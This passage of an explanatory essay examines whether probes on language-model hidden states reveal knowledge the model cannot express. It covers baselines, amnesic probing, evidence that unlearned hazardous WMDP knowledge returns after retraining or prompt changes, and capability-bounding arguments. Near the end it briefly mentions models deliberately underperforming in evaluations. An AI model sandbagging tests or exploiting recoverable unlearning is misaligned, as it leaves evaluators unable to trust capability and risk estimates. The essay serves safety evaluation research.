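H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the hidden state, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's average cross-entropy on new data estimates an upper limit for it. A better probe lowers that limit and so gives a better estimate of the information the hidden state carries about the label. On this account, we don't have to choose between saying that a probe read the answer and saying that it learned the task.

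A model computes its hidden states from the text, and no computation can add information about the label that the text lacked. If different sentences always produce different hidden states, the hidden states carry exactly the same information as the sentence. In this sense, "327+471=" already contains the sum before any model processes it. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easy information is to extract, although they don't offer a measure of it. They also estimated how much information about parts of speech the hidden states of BERT, an early language model, carry in 11 languages. The estimate was higher than for simple word vectors in only five languages, and by less than 9%.

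*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the other end of the network, where the model turns its last hidden state into scores and then into an answer. Each step can lose information about the correct answer but can't add any. If all the loss comes in the second step, a probe on the hidden state can beat the model's answers even though the scores contain all the information the probe found. For the model that always answered YES, most of the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's came from this second step. To find information that the scores lack, researchers have to compare a classifier trained on the hidden states with one trained on the scores.

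Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reject the idea that probes should measure information in the ordinary sense. An encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the decrypted version, but a reader without the key can use only one of them. They measure usable information instead, which depends on V, the set of probes a researcher allows:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

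Here Y is the label, H_V(Y) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any probe in V can reach without the hidden state, and H_V(Y | R) is the lowest that any can reach with it. With four equally likely options, H_V(Y) is 2 bits. If the best linear probe gives the right option a probability of 0.5 on every question, H_V(Y | R) is 1 bit, leaving 1 bit of usable information. Usable information can increase from one layer to the next, because a layer may convert hard-to-read information into a form that a linear probe can read. It makes sense to credit the model for that conversion, but the amount of credit depends on which probes the researcher puts in V.

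Conditional probing uses this idea to separate what the hidden states add from what a simpler source already provides. Researchers train one probe on a baseline, such as features of the visible text, and another on the baseline and the hidden states together, then take the difference in performance. This can give a different result from subtracting the baseline's score from that of a probe trained on the hidden states alone. Suppose a text classifier scores 65% on the invented test, a probe on the hidden states scores 75%, and a probe with both inputs scores 80%. The hidden states add 10 points by subtraction and 15 by conditional probing, because they had lost some useful details of the text.

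Hewitt and colleagues found that the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, seemed to have 0.20 bits more usable information about parts of speech than the input layer, while the second layer had only 0.16 bits more. When they also gave the probes the input layer, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so most of the apparent loss between the two layers was of information already available in the input. For a capability estimate, a sensible baseline would combine text features with the model's own output scores. Any accuracy the hidden states added beyond this baseline would be the best candidate for knowledge the model has but doesn't express.

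### How baselines changed one study's results

Acharya and colleagues used simple baselines instead of random labels. No word appeared in both the training and test data, and they compared each probe with the best predictor that saw only basic properties of the word, such as its length and which letters it contained, regardless of order. They call this predictor's accuracy the floor.

One experiment tested how much of a probe's success at decoding a word's last letter remained when the prompt never asked about that letter. Half remained when measured against always guessing the most common letter, but none remained when measured against the floor. The apparent knowledge was therefore information about length and letters that any classifier could get from the word.

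On another task, counting how often a given letter occurs in a word, the probes beat the floor in only 2 of the 16 models, because the questions contained clues to the answers. A word with three of the same letter has to be fairly long, so length alone predicted the count 43.9% of the time, compared with 31.1% for always giving the most common count. Balancing the lengths didn't solve the problem, because the letter in the question was also a clue. About half of the questions with the answer "three" asked about the letter e. Once the researchers removed these shortcuts, probes beat the new floor in 14 of the 16 models, by up to 26 points, so the hidden states did contain information about the counts that the first version of the test couldn't have shown.

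Even a probe that passes these checks has an advantage over the model. Acharya and colleagues trained their probes on hundreds of labelled examples but gave the models only three in the prompt, so they caution against reading the gap between probe and model as a measure of the model's unused ability.

A probe that relies on a shortcut is less likely to work when the format changes. Sun and colleagues took classifiers that predicted from hidden states whether Gemma would get a bare addition right, and applied them without retraining to the steps of written solutions to word problems. The classifiers were right about 85% of the time, close to the accuracy of classifiers trained on such steps. This is good evidence that the signal doesn't depend on one prompt format, although both settings used additions and an equals sign.

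### When a probe finds too little

A probe can also miss information that the model has. Sun and colleagues' simplest probe computed one weighted sum and rounded it to the nearest digit. It did poorly at every layer, while a probe with separate weights for each digit was about 92% accurate at predicting the model's own output. In the deeper layers, the digits lie roughly on a circle, with 9 next to 0, and no single direction puts the points of a circle in order. Lee and colleagues list other curved arrangements, including circles for days of the week and spirals for numbers.

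A network may represent more concepts than its hidden state has dimensions, in which case their directions have to overlap. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a linear probe may then fail to recover a concept even though the network represents it as a direction. Recovering it takes a nonlinear method that assumes only a few concepts are active at once.

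The probe's training examples can hide a signal too. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tried to read a digit of a number in the question from the last token of the prompt. On new questions, ordinary probes were right 12% to 27% of the time, little better than the 10% expected from guessing. The researchers then wrote ten versions of each question that differed only in that digit, and subtracted the average hidden state of the ten from each version's hidden state. This left mostly the effect of the digit. In three models, a probe trained on the result was right 79% to 88% of the time, even on types of question it hadn't seen. The original hidden states had contained the digit, but larger differences between the questions had obscured it. Every other detail the researchers varied also left a trace at the last token, including irrelevant numbers and a colour word. This is another reason to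 doubt that the model computed a value just because a probe can read it.

Information occasionally affects a model's output even though none of the usual tools can decode it. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in which researchers added a vector representing a task to the hidden states. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, this steered the output toward the right answer even though two kinds of lens and a two-layer probe had failed to decode it.

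A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a model encodes no more correct answers than it outputs. Park and colleagues found a gap of almost zero on MMLU STEM, but they used linear probes on one token's hidden state, which could have missed answers stored in another form or at an earlier token.

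## Can the model act on what a probe reads?

Even if a probe passes every control and the hidden states contain the right answer, the model may be unable to use it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that being able to decode information from a model doesn't show that the model uses it robustly or causally.

Suppose gallium is the answer to the question about which of four metals melts at the lowest temperature. Saying that the model "knows" this could mean several things, and each needs its own test.

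| Claim about the answer | What would show it |
|---|---|
| It is decodable | A probe picks gallium from the hidden state |
| The model's computation uses it | Removing or changing the information changes the output |
| The model can state it | The model writes "gallium" when asked |
| The model can act on it | The model chooses gallium in a longer task, such as designing a heat-sensitive fuse, and continues correctly from there |

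One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, people use many grammar rules they can't state, and a student can recite a formula but be unable to solve a problem with it.

### When does a hidden state represent something?

Philosophers have long asked what makes an internal state represent a property when many states merely correlate with it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three widely held criteria into tests for language models. For a given task, a model's hidden states represent a property if they meet these conditions:

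- Information: the hidden states carry information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: a hidden state could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

A probe that succeeds on unseen inputs is enough to establish information. To establish use, a researcher has to reduce what the hidden state carries about the property, leave the rest of it unchanged, and check whether the model does worse. The difficulty is that nobody knows how the later layers read the information. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for those layers, keeping only plausible ones, such as linear probes that are no larger than they need to be. An edit a removes information from a hidden state h if, for every such probe g,

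H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities the probe gives the possible labels. A probe that gives four options probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.24 bits. If the edit changes them to 0.25 each, the entropy rises to 2 bits, the maximum.

Harding includes misrepresentation because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. In one example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model mistook the noun "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if a hidden state can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

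This kind of explanation doesn't account for the 50 questions that only the probe gets right. Judging by the probe's output, the hidden state contains the right option, so the error arises in the later layers.

In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) rejects the misrepresentation criterion. If two drivers have the same map of Toronto and one reads it upside down, that driver will get lost as reliably as the other arrives. Yetman instead requires that the system can exploit a state's information about a feature, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to that feature, and that the state plays a causal role in the behaviour. The behaviour can be robustly wrong, as it was when Qwen3-4B ranked false conclusions above true ones after Villuri and colleagues changed the answer labels. On Yetman's account, that model could represent which conclusions are valid, if interventions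 confirmed the causal role. It would still give users wrong answers, so a model can represent and use a fact without being able to answer a question about it.

Yetman also objects to tying representation to one task, since a map of Toronto helps with any journey in the city. This seems right for capability estimates, because a developer worried about weapons cares whether a model can use its chemistry knowledge outside a quiz. Harding's narrower version is easier to test, but a positive result would show only that the model uses that knowledge in the quiz.

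*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) gives a reason to keep error in the account. It discusses a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor: if an animal's internal state occurs when it sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow on a dark night, why does the state mean "horse" and not "horse or cow on a dark night"? The paper answers partly that how later parts of a system use a state helps determine what the state means. Probes on TruthfulQA have the same problem, since when the true answers are also the cautiously worded ones, the benchmark's labels can't show which property a probe is detecting. Editing the state and seeing which answers change might show which it is.

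### Removing information from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT uses the grammatical information that probes find in it. They removed a property from the last layer's hidden states, then measured how well BERT could still predict words.

Their method trains a linear probe for the property and deletes the direction that the probe relies on. If w is the probe's weight vector, the new hidden state is

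h′ = h − w (w·h)/(w·w)

For a hidden state of (3, 1) and weights of (1, 1), w·h is 4 and w·w is 2, so the new state is (1, −1). This edit makes the probe's weighted sum zero for every hidden state. Other directions may still carry the property, so the researchers train a new probe on the edited states, delete its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

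| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, broad categories | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

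The probe identified phrase starts with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common label, but removing this information did not reduce the model's word accuracy. Removing part-of-speech information lowered word accuracy by 32 points, while random removal lowered it by less than 5. When Elazar and colleagues gave the part-of-speech labels back and retrained the output stage, word accuracy recovered fully, which suggests that the loss came from the missing labels. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of removal.

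The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret. BERT's hidden states have 768 entries, so deleting 738 directions removes almost all the information in them, and deleting random directions did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs this information, but the difference between 7.1% accuracy after the targeted deletion and 12.3% after the random one is weak support.

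It is also too strong to say that BERT does not use phrase boundaries. In these tests, BERT's input included the words it was predicting. When the researchers hid those words, accuracy started at 57.7%. Removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for random removal. The deletion affected only the last layer, so earlier layers may already have used phrase boundaries, as Elazar and colleagues suggest.

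An evaluator could apply the same method to the invented test by deleting the directions that predict the right option. If accuracy fell sharply on the 100 questions that both the model and the probe get right, and deleting random directions had little effect, the model would be using the information in the deleted directions. But the method can't tell us much about the 50 questions that only the probe gets right, because the model already gets them wrong. For those, the evaluator would need an intervention that could make a wrong answer right.

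### The right word in the last layer

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, looked for correct answers inside failed runs. Their prompts gave two keys different values, such as "apple" and "banana", with filler text after each, and then asked for the first key's value. The filler repeated the competing word 12 times. With 256 tokens in each stretch of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 20.0% of the time.

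They trained a linear probe on the last layer's hidden state at the point where the model answers. On unseen trials in which the model had printed a wrong word from the candidate list, the probe identified the right word 73.9% of the time. A probe at the middle layer was right only 8.3% of the time, so the information seems to reach the answer position in the later layers. With 512 tokens in each stretch, the model was never right, and the last-layer probe's accuracy on the same kind of error fell to 39.0%.

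Karim and colleagues compare the 73.9% with a chance level of about 2%, because there were roughly 50 candidate words. That baseline is probably too low. The prompt is built around two of those words, so a probe that could detect which candidates had appeared would be right about half the time by picking one of the two at random. It might do better by learning to avoid the word that the filler repeats. In a second task, one key took several values in turn (three in the paper's example), and the correct answer was the first. The probe scored 35.4%, about what guessing among three words would give.

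The researchers also used activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes. They copied one component at a time from a run with harmless filler into a run with the repeated competitor. If m is the right word's score minus the competitor's, the share of the margin that a copy restores is

(m after copying − m in the failed run) / (m in the good run − m in the failed run)

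The best single component restored 0.36 of the margin on average in a Gemma model and 0.18 in a Qwen model. If the margin was 6 in the good run and −4 in the failed one, restoring 0.36 of the difference would bring it to −0.4, and the wrong word would still score higher. So these copies moved the scores in the right direction, but no single component accounted for the failure.

Karim and colleagues got a much larger effect by restating the correct value every 128 tokens in the filler before the question, which raised Qwen's score from 0 to 399 out of 400 at a distance of 1,024 tokens. But these reminders give the model the answer again, close to the question, so the result doesn't show that the model can use the value the probe read. Karim and colleagues also designed controls with irrelevant and wrong reminders, but they report results only for correct ones. Park and colleagues' KAPPA edits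 are a closer test because their target scores come from the failed run itself, although the probes they use were trained on correct answers.

### Reading every card and choosing the wrong ones

In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) gave a grid of cards to models that accept images. Each card showed an item's cost, weight, colour, type and compatible items. When the grid had eight cards, the model had to choose three that met a budget, a weight limit and several other rules, and only one combination met them all.

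When asked about one card at a time, Qwen2.5-VL-3B read every detail of all eight cards correctly in 90.5% of grids, but it chose a valid set in only 5.75%. Even in the 362 grids where it had read everything correctly, it rarely combined those details into a valid choice, succeeding in 5.8%.

Probes detected some information about the solution before the model began to answer. Across four models, they predicted whether a card belonged to the solution with an average AUC of 0.685 to 0.729, which is far from solving the problem. Even a decoder that was right about each card 80% of the time, with independent errors, would get all eight cards right in only 17% of grids.

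For the patching experiment, Dai and colleagues changed one card outside the solution so that it looked cheap and light but was incompatible with the others, which left the correct choice unchanged. They kept the cases where the model answered the original grid correctly and the altered one wrongly, then replaced the altered prompt's hidden states with those from the original.

There were 99 such cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B with four cards. Replacing the states after the first layer produced a valid answer in 96.0% of them, while using states from an unrelated grid never did. Replacement still worked in 87.9% of cases at layer 24, but in only 3.0% at layer 27.

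The success at the first layer is unsurprising, because replacing all of the prompt's states that early is almost the same as showing the model the original grid. The collapse by layer 27 shows roughly when a correction comes too late. One likely reason for it is that the researchers replaced only the prompt's states, and by that layer the answer tokens had already taken in information from the altered prompt.

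All the successful replacements came from runs that the model got right. They show that its later layers can turn a good set of hidden states into a valid answer. The experiment doesn't test whether those layers could use the partial information in a failed run.

### Recognising an answer and producing one

In a multiple-choice test, the probe is given the right answer and only has to rank it first, so it can succeed even when the model doesn't produce that answer itself. For 9% of questions, Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

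Most of the information in a multiple-choice answer comes from whoever wrote the options. Choosing one name from a million takes about 20 bits, but choosing one from a list of four takes only 2. The person who wrote the list supplied the other 18, so crediting the model with the name would credit it with that person's contribution too.

Ranking is more useful when the model can produce the right answer occasionally. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and a perfect ranker chooses among n independent attempts, the chance of success is

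1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of being right, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one right answer. At one in a million, that chance falls to 0.1%, so the ranker almost never has a right answer to choose.

The ranker also has to be very accurate. If it scores one wrong answer in 200 above the right one, a thousand attempts would include about five such answers, and it would usually select one of them. This may be one reason choosing among samples with a probe helped so little in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment.

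Small gains can still add up in a long task. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 tries. If using a probe to rank several attempts at each step raised the success rate per step to 80%, the model would complete the task about once in nine tries. A probe trained on quiz questions might not work on the steps of a plan, though, so an evaluator would get better evidence from building the combined system and measuring its output than from the probe's quiz score.

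### Trying ordinary elicitation

It makes sense to try easier ways of getting the answer out before building such a system. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) uses the idea of task demands from developmental psychology. Task demands are whatever a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. In addition to the grammar test with "Every child has studied", Hu and Frank compared more and less demanding tests of analogies, reflective reasoning and word prediction. Models did worse on the more demanding tests, and the difference was larger for models with fewer parameters and less training data.

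Their results fit Park and colleagues' finding that the probe-output gap on TruthfulQA shrinks, in percentage points, as Qwen3 models get larger. They also suggest that the demands of answering can cause some of the gap. But those demands are often part of the real task. Someone who asks for instructions needs the model to write them, so a test that removes the writing may overstate how much the model would help them.

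Worked examples can reduce the demands of the format, and they recentred the YES-NO margins in Villuri and colleagues' logic test. Written reasoning lets the model do more computation. When Dai and colleagues let Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct reason through the cards before choosing, its accuracy on 195 eight-card grids rose from 5.6% to 48.2%. Reasoning corrected 89 answers and turned 6 correct answers wrong. They had probed other models but not this one, so we can't tell from this result whether probes would have predicted which answers reasoning would fix.

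Other prompts helped much less. Asking Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write out all the cards before choosing left its eight-card score at about 5%. When the researchers passed its written-out cards to a program that searched for a valid set, the score was 92.3%. That score reflects the model and the program together, because the model supplied usable descriptions of the cards but the program combined them to find the set.

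A failed attempt at elicitation may also be the evaluator's fault. Dai and colleagues tested a version of the 8-billion-parameter model that is trained to reason at length. It reached its token limit on all 195 grids and gave a valid answer to at most one. That score is almost no evidence of whether it could solve the problem with a higher limit.

An evaluator who samples a model's answers repeatedly needs a rule for choosing the final one. Accepting any right answer among many attempts would inflate the score, as a large k does with Hits@k. Taking the most common answer avoids this if the evaluator chooses that rule in advance.

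Fine-tuning is the closest comparison to a probe because both learn from labelled answers. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT2-XL beat its probe on two of three datasets. A fair comparison would give both methods the same examples, and few enough that neither could learn much from them. Fifty labels on four-option questions carry at most 100 bits. If training on them leads a model to answer unrelated factual questions correctly, the model almost certainly had those facts already. This is less clear for sums or logic puzzles, because a few examples might be enough for the model to learn a general method.

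In the invented test, suppose that with written reasoning the model correctly answers 35 of the 50 questions that only the probe had got right. It also correctly answers 8 of the 40 that both had got wrong, but misses 3 of the 110 it had previously got right. The model now gets 150 questions right, or 75%, the same as the probe. The developer can use that score without deciding whether probe accuracy counts, because the answers are in the model's own text.

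The probe would also have helped predict, before the model reasoned, which of its errors reasoning would correct. Reasoning corrected 70% of the errors where the probe was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. Some of this difference may exist only because certain questions are easier for any method.

### Knowledge that serves only planning

The information in the hidden states may be useful to the model even if thorough elicitation fails. The model might use a fact when planning even though it can't give that fact as an answer.

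The model trained on records of Othello games is a clear precedent for a model using information it has no way of stating. It outputs only moves, so nobody can ask it where the discs are. But probes can read the board from its hidden states, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recounts that editing this internal board affects the model's behaviour.

Mallen and colleagues' "Bob" prompts may be another case. An obvious way to produce Bob's incorrect sum is to work out the correct sum and change its first digit. If the model does this, it is using the correct sum even though it doesn't output it.

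In the Othello case, however, ordinary testing had already shown that the model could make legal moves. Yetman reports that up to 99.99% of its moves were legal, and that the figure was 99.98% even after training that left out a quarter of the possible games. The probe helped explain this ability but didn't add to it.

The same approach works for facts that a model can't state. An evaluator could give the model 20 planning tasks that each depend on choosing the right metal from four, without asking which metal melts first. Random choices would get about 5 right, and 12 or more only about once in 1,000 tries. If the model got 12 or more right, it would have shown the knowledge through its actions. The evaluator could then delete the information from the model's hidden states, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT, and see whether its plans got worse than they would after a random deletion.

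There is also some reason to doubt that information that never reaches a one-word answer would survive in a long plan. Karim and colleagues describe a model counting the letter r in "strawberry". Its written working was right, but as the working grew longer, it gave 6 and then 8 as its final answer. A model could lose a fact in this way at many points in a plan.

The objection is strongest for a model that uses its knowledge only in situations that evaluators haven't tried. For example, someone who tested Mallen and colleagues' models only with Bob prompts would have missed what the models could do with Alice prompts. A probe's result can be a reason to test more situations. But a language model affects the world only through the tokens it produces, whether they form an answer, a program or a command to a tool. Information that didn't change those tokens in any situation couldn't help anyone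 build a weapon.

For the weapons test, an evaluator could write planning tasks that depend on the 50 facts only the probe got right, and others that depend on the 40 facts neither the probe nor the model got right. If the model did equally badly on both sets, the evaluator would have little reason to think the information behind the probe's extra answers helped the model plan.

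## Does a probe score set an upper limit on what a model can do?

A model that fails every planning task one evaluator writes may still succeed at a task somebody else writes. If a model reliably gets 110 of 200 questions right, it can do at least that well, so the score is a lower bound on its capability. Someone deciding whether to release the model needs an upper bound, a level it won't exceed no matter who uses it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment.

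A probe score may look like such a cap. Since the output step can't add information about the right answer, the best possible decoder of the last hidden state must do at least as well as the model on a one-token answer. But researchers don't have the best possible decoder. They have a probe, which can miss information, so all they know is that

output accuracy ≤ accuracy of the best possible decoder ≥ probe accuracy

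Neither the output score nor the probe score limits the other. Park and colleagues found that Qwen3 14B's output scored higher than its probe on GSM8k. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) claims that a successful linear probe gives a lower bound on the information in the hidden state, provided researchers compare its accuracy with a suitable baseline. This bound doesn't cover what the model can do with that information.

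### Too high and too low

A probe score overstates capability when the model can't use what the probe reads. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that a hidden state can carry a large amount of information while none of it reaches the output. Suppose U is the output matrix and v is a direction in hidden-state space for which

Uv = λ(1, 1, …, 1)

Moving the hidden state along v then adds the same amount to every token's score. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the move adds 5 to each, softmax still gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Only the output matrix comes after the last layer, so a probe there could read a fact from the position along v correctly every time even though that fact has no effect on the output. Information in an earlier layer could still affect the output if later layers moved it into a direction that changes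 the tokens' relative scores.

A probe score can also be too low, because it usually comes from one pass through the network. Each token of written reasoning starts another pass, and the model can build on what it has already written. In Villuri and colleagues' logic test, reasoning raised the smallest model's accuracy to match its probe's. In the invented test, reasoning also let the model correctly answer 8 questions that both the probe and the original output had got wrong. The model or the probe got 168 of the 200 questions (84%) right at least once, and another method might add more.

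Tools can raise performance much more, as a search program did in Dai and colleagues' card test. Further training can raise it even more because it changes the weights. Studies of knowledge removal show that a probe score can be far below the performance a model reaches after such training.

### Probing for knowledge that should be gone

Unlearning is additional training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Researchers sometimes probe the model afterwards to check that the knowledge is gone. A low probe score can show that little or none of it is left only if the score is an upper limit on how much can be recovered.

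*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test for this purpose, with 4,157 four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions cover knowledge close to dangerous material but leave out the most sensitive information. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into the steps needed to make a weapon.

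The unlearning method trains a model to produce different hidden states on hazardous text while leaving its hidden states on other text nearly unchanged. The table shows output accuracy before and after unlearning, with MMLU as a check on general knowledge. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, before | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
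| Zephyr 7B, after | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi 34B, before | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi 34B, after | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

Because a model might keep knowledge that its output doesn't reveal, Li and colleagues trained linear probes at every layer on half of the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than guessing. Li and colleagues took this to suggest that the method had altered the model enough to prevent it from recalling the information, rather than just hiding the information superficially. An automated attack on one question from each subject also failed against the altered Yi model, although it had quickly succeeded against the original.

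The probe results suggest that the answers were no longer easy to read from the hidden states, but they are much weaker evidence that the model as a whole had lost the knowledge. The method works by changing hidden states on hazardous text, so a probe on those states tests what the training altered. The weights that stored the facts could have remained largely intact. A hidden state in a model of Zephyr's size has about 4,000 numbers, while the model has 7 billion weights.

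A linear probe can still detect some failures of unlearning. In image classifiers, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) found that several unlearning methods cut accuracy on a removed category to zero, but a linear probe could easily recover the category. The paper calls linear probing a useful but incomplete check. A high probe score after unlearning is good evidence that something remains, but a low score may mean only that the information is somewhere the probe didn't test.

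### When retraining brings it back

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested what remained in the weights. They divided the facts that a model was supposed to have lost into two groups, retrained the model on one group and tested it on the other. The groups had to be independent, so that knowing the first wouldn't help anyone guess the second. If the retrained model then answered questions about the second group, it must still have had those facts in its weights. Their measure compares it with a model that never went through unlearning:

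recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

Both accuracies are for the second group. For facts learned in pretraining, including a filtered set of WMDP questions, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods Deeb and Roger tested. One was RMU, which later papers credit to Li and colleagues and which also alters hidden states. When Deeb and Roger retrained the RMU version of Zephyr that Li and colleagues had provided, it regained most of its lost accuracy.

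The recovery rate somewhat exaggerates how much knowledge came back, because guessing already scores 25% on four-option questions. If the original model scored 60%, a model that knew nothing would still have a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which is about 79% of what the original knew if we count only points above guessing.

Deeb and Roger also checked that the test worked. They took a model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays and retrained it on some of them. It reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the rest, so learning some birthdays taught it little about the others. They then taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, and trained only the second half to hide them, so they knew the facts were still present. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of the hidden birthdays brought it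 back to 83% on the rest.

Deeb and Roger argue that linear probes may recover information from hidden states but are not powerful enough to detect what is in the weights. They point out that probes on RMU models score poorly even though other researchers have extracted harmful information from those models. On questions about the years of historical events, they strengthened unlearning until accuracy on unrelated material fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered much of the supposedly lost information.

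But a failure to recover facts by retraining doesn't prove that they are gone. When Deeb and Roger taught models the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then removed them, recovery rates were below 35% for two of the three removal methods. They suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. An unlearning method might also hide each fact in a separate part of the network, so that recovering some wouldn't recover the others. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which don't divide neatly into independent facts. Retraining therefore gives another lower bound, though it was much higher than the one from linear probes in these experiments.

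Retraining on material unrelated to the missing facts can have a similar effect. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance on WMDP. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In networks where researchers could track logical clauses in the weights, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses mostly moved the weights back along the path that erasure had taken. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a model retrained without the removed content should ideally still lack it after fine-tuning on harmless data, but unlearned models tend to recover it.

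### A stronger probe

One response to the failure of linear probes is to use a better probe. Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a decoder at each layer to write answers in words, starting from the model's own output matrix. The RMU model answered 31.2% of WMDP's biosecurity questions correctly, against 41.6% and 42.5% for models treated with two other unlearning methods, so RMU looked better by output accuracy. But the decoders recovered substantially more hazardous content from the RMU model than from the other two. The decoders were trained on answers to other questions in the same set, so some of their success may come from that training. Running the same decoders on a model that had never seen the material would show how much.

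Reisizadeh and colleagues also compared several methods for making a model forget a set of news articles. They measured how closely the model's continuation of an article matched the real text. Before unlearning, the model scored 56.3 on this measure.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 |
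| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 |

SimNPO's score after retraining is higher than the original model's, so not all of the increase can be recovered memory. The model was retrained on a small part of the text it was supposed to forget and then tested on the same collection, so it learned some of the material during retraining. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by using two independent groups of facts.

PARS, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, trains the model so that decoders can't recover the text from its hidden states. It resisted retraining better than the other methods, but its score still rose from 0.9 to 26.8. Training a model until one kind of probe fails therefore doesn't make that probe's score an upper bound.

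*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) objects that retraining effectively produces a new model, so the knowledge it recovers isn't evidence about the old one. Proponents of the conditional analysis of abilities would partly agree, though they accept success after light retraining as indirect evidence. But the paper also reports recovering supposedly removed knowledge by changing only the prompt. Its method recovered about twice as much as repeated random sampling, which should worry a company that offers a model only through its own service. The objection to retraining matters less for a model whose weights are public, since anyone with enough computing power can retrain it.

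### From a proxy task to a limit

If a probe can't supply the upper bound, evaluators need another way to argue for one. Redwood Research describes a method with four steps. The evaluator chooses a measure of risk, designs a proxy task that resembles the dangerous activity or includes easier parts of it, tries to get the model's best possible performance on that task, and extrapolates from the result to a limit on the risk. In the invented weapons test, the 200 questions are the proxy, and the risk might be the chance that someone succeeds in building a weapon with the model's help.

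This reasoning assumes that the testers can get at least as much out of the model as the people they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors might get as much out of a model as a lone attacker could, but not as much as everyone who works on a model with public weights. The result also holds only while the model and the ways of using it stay the same. A developer that keeps the weights secure can repeat the test as methods improve, but it can't withdraw weights it has already published.

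The model must also do nearly as well in the test as it would in use. Evaluators can try to ensure this by training it on the dangerous task, but Redwood Research points out that this works only if any tendency to underperform in the test also appears in training, the training penalises it, and the penalty removes it. People may also be unable to recognise or demonstrate the strategies that suit a model best.

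A probe doesn't satisfy these assumptions. Training a probe doesn't train the model to perform better, and the probe's score on one pass is weak evidence of what a determined user could get from the model with longer reasoning, tools or retraining. Even if a probe measured the model's knowledge perfectly, evaluators would still have to infer the risk from that proxy.

### What happened in a laboratory

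In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems. It was unclear whether a model with that score could help a beginner do the work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 participants access to language models and the internet, and 76 access to the internet alone. Participants spent eight weeks on tasks that represent parts of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The language models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had no safety classifiers, the filters that block hazardous requests.

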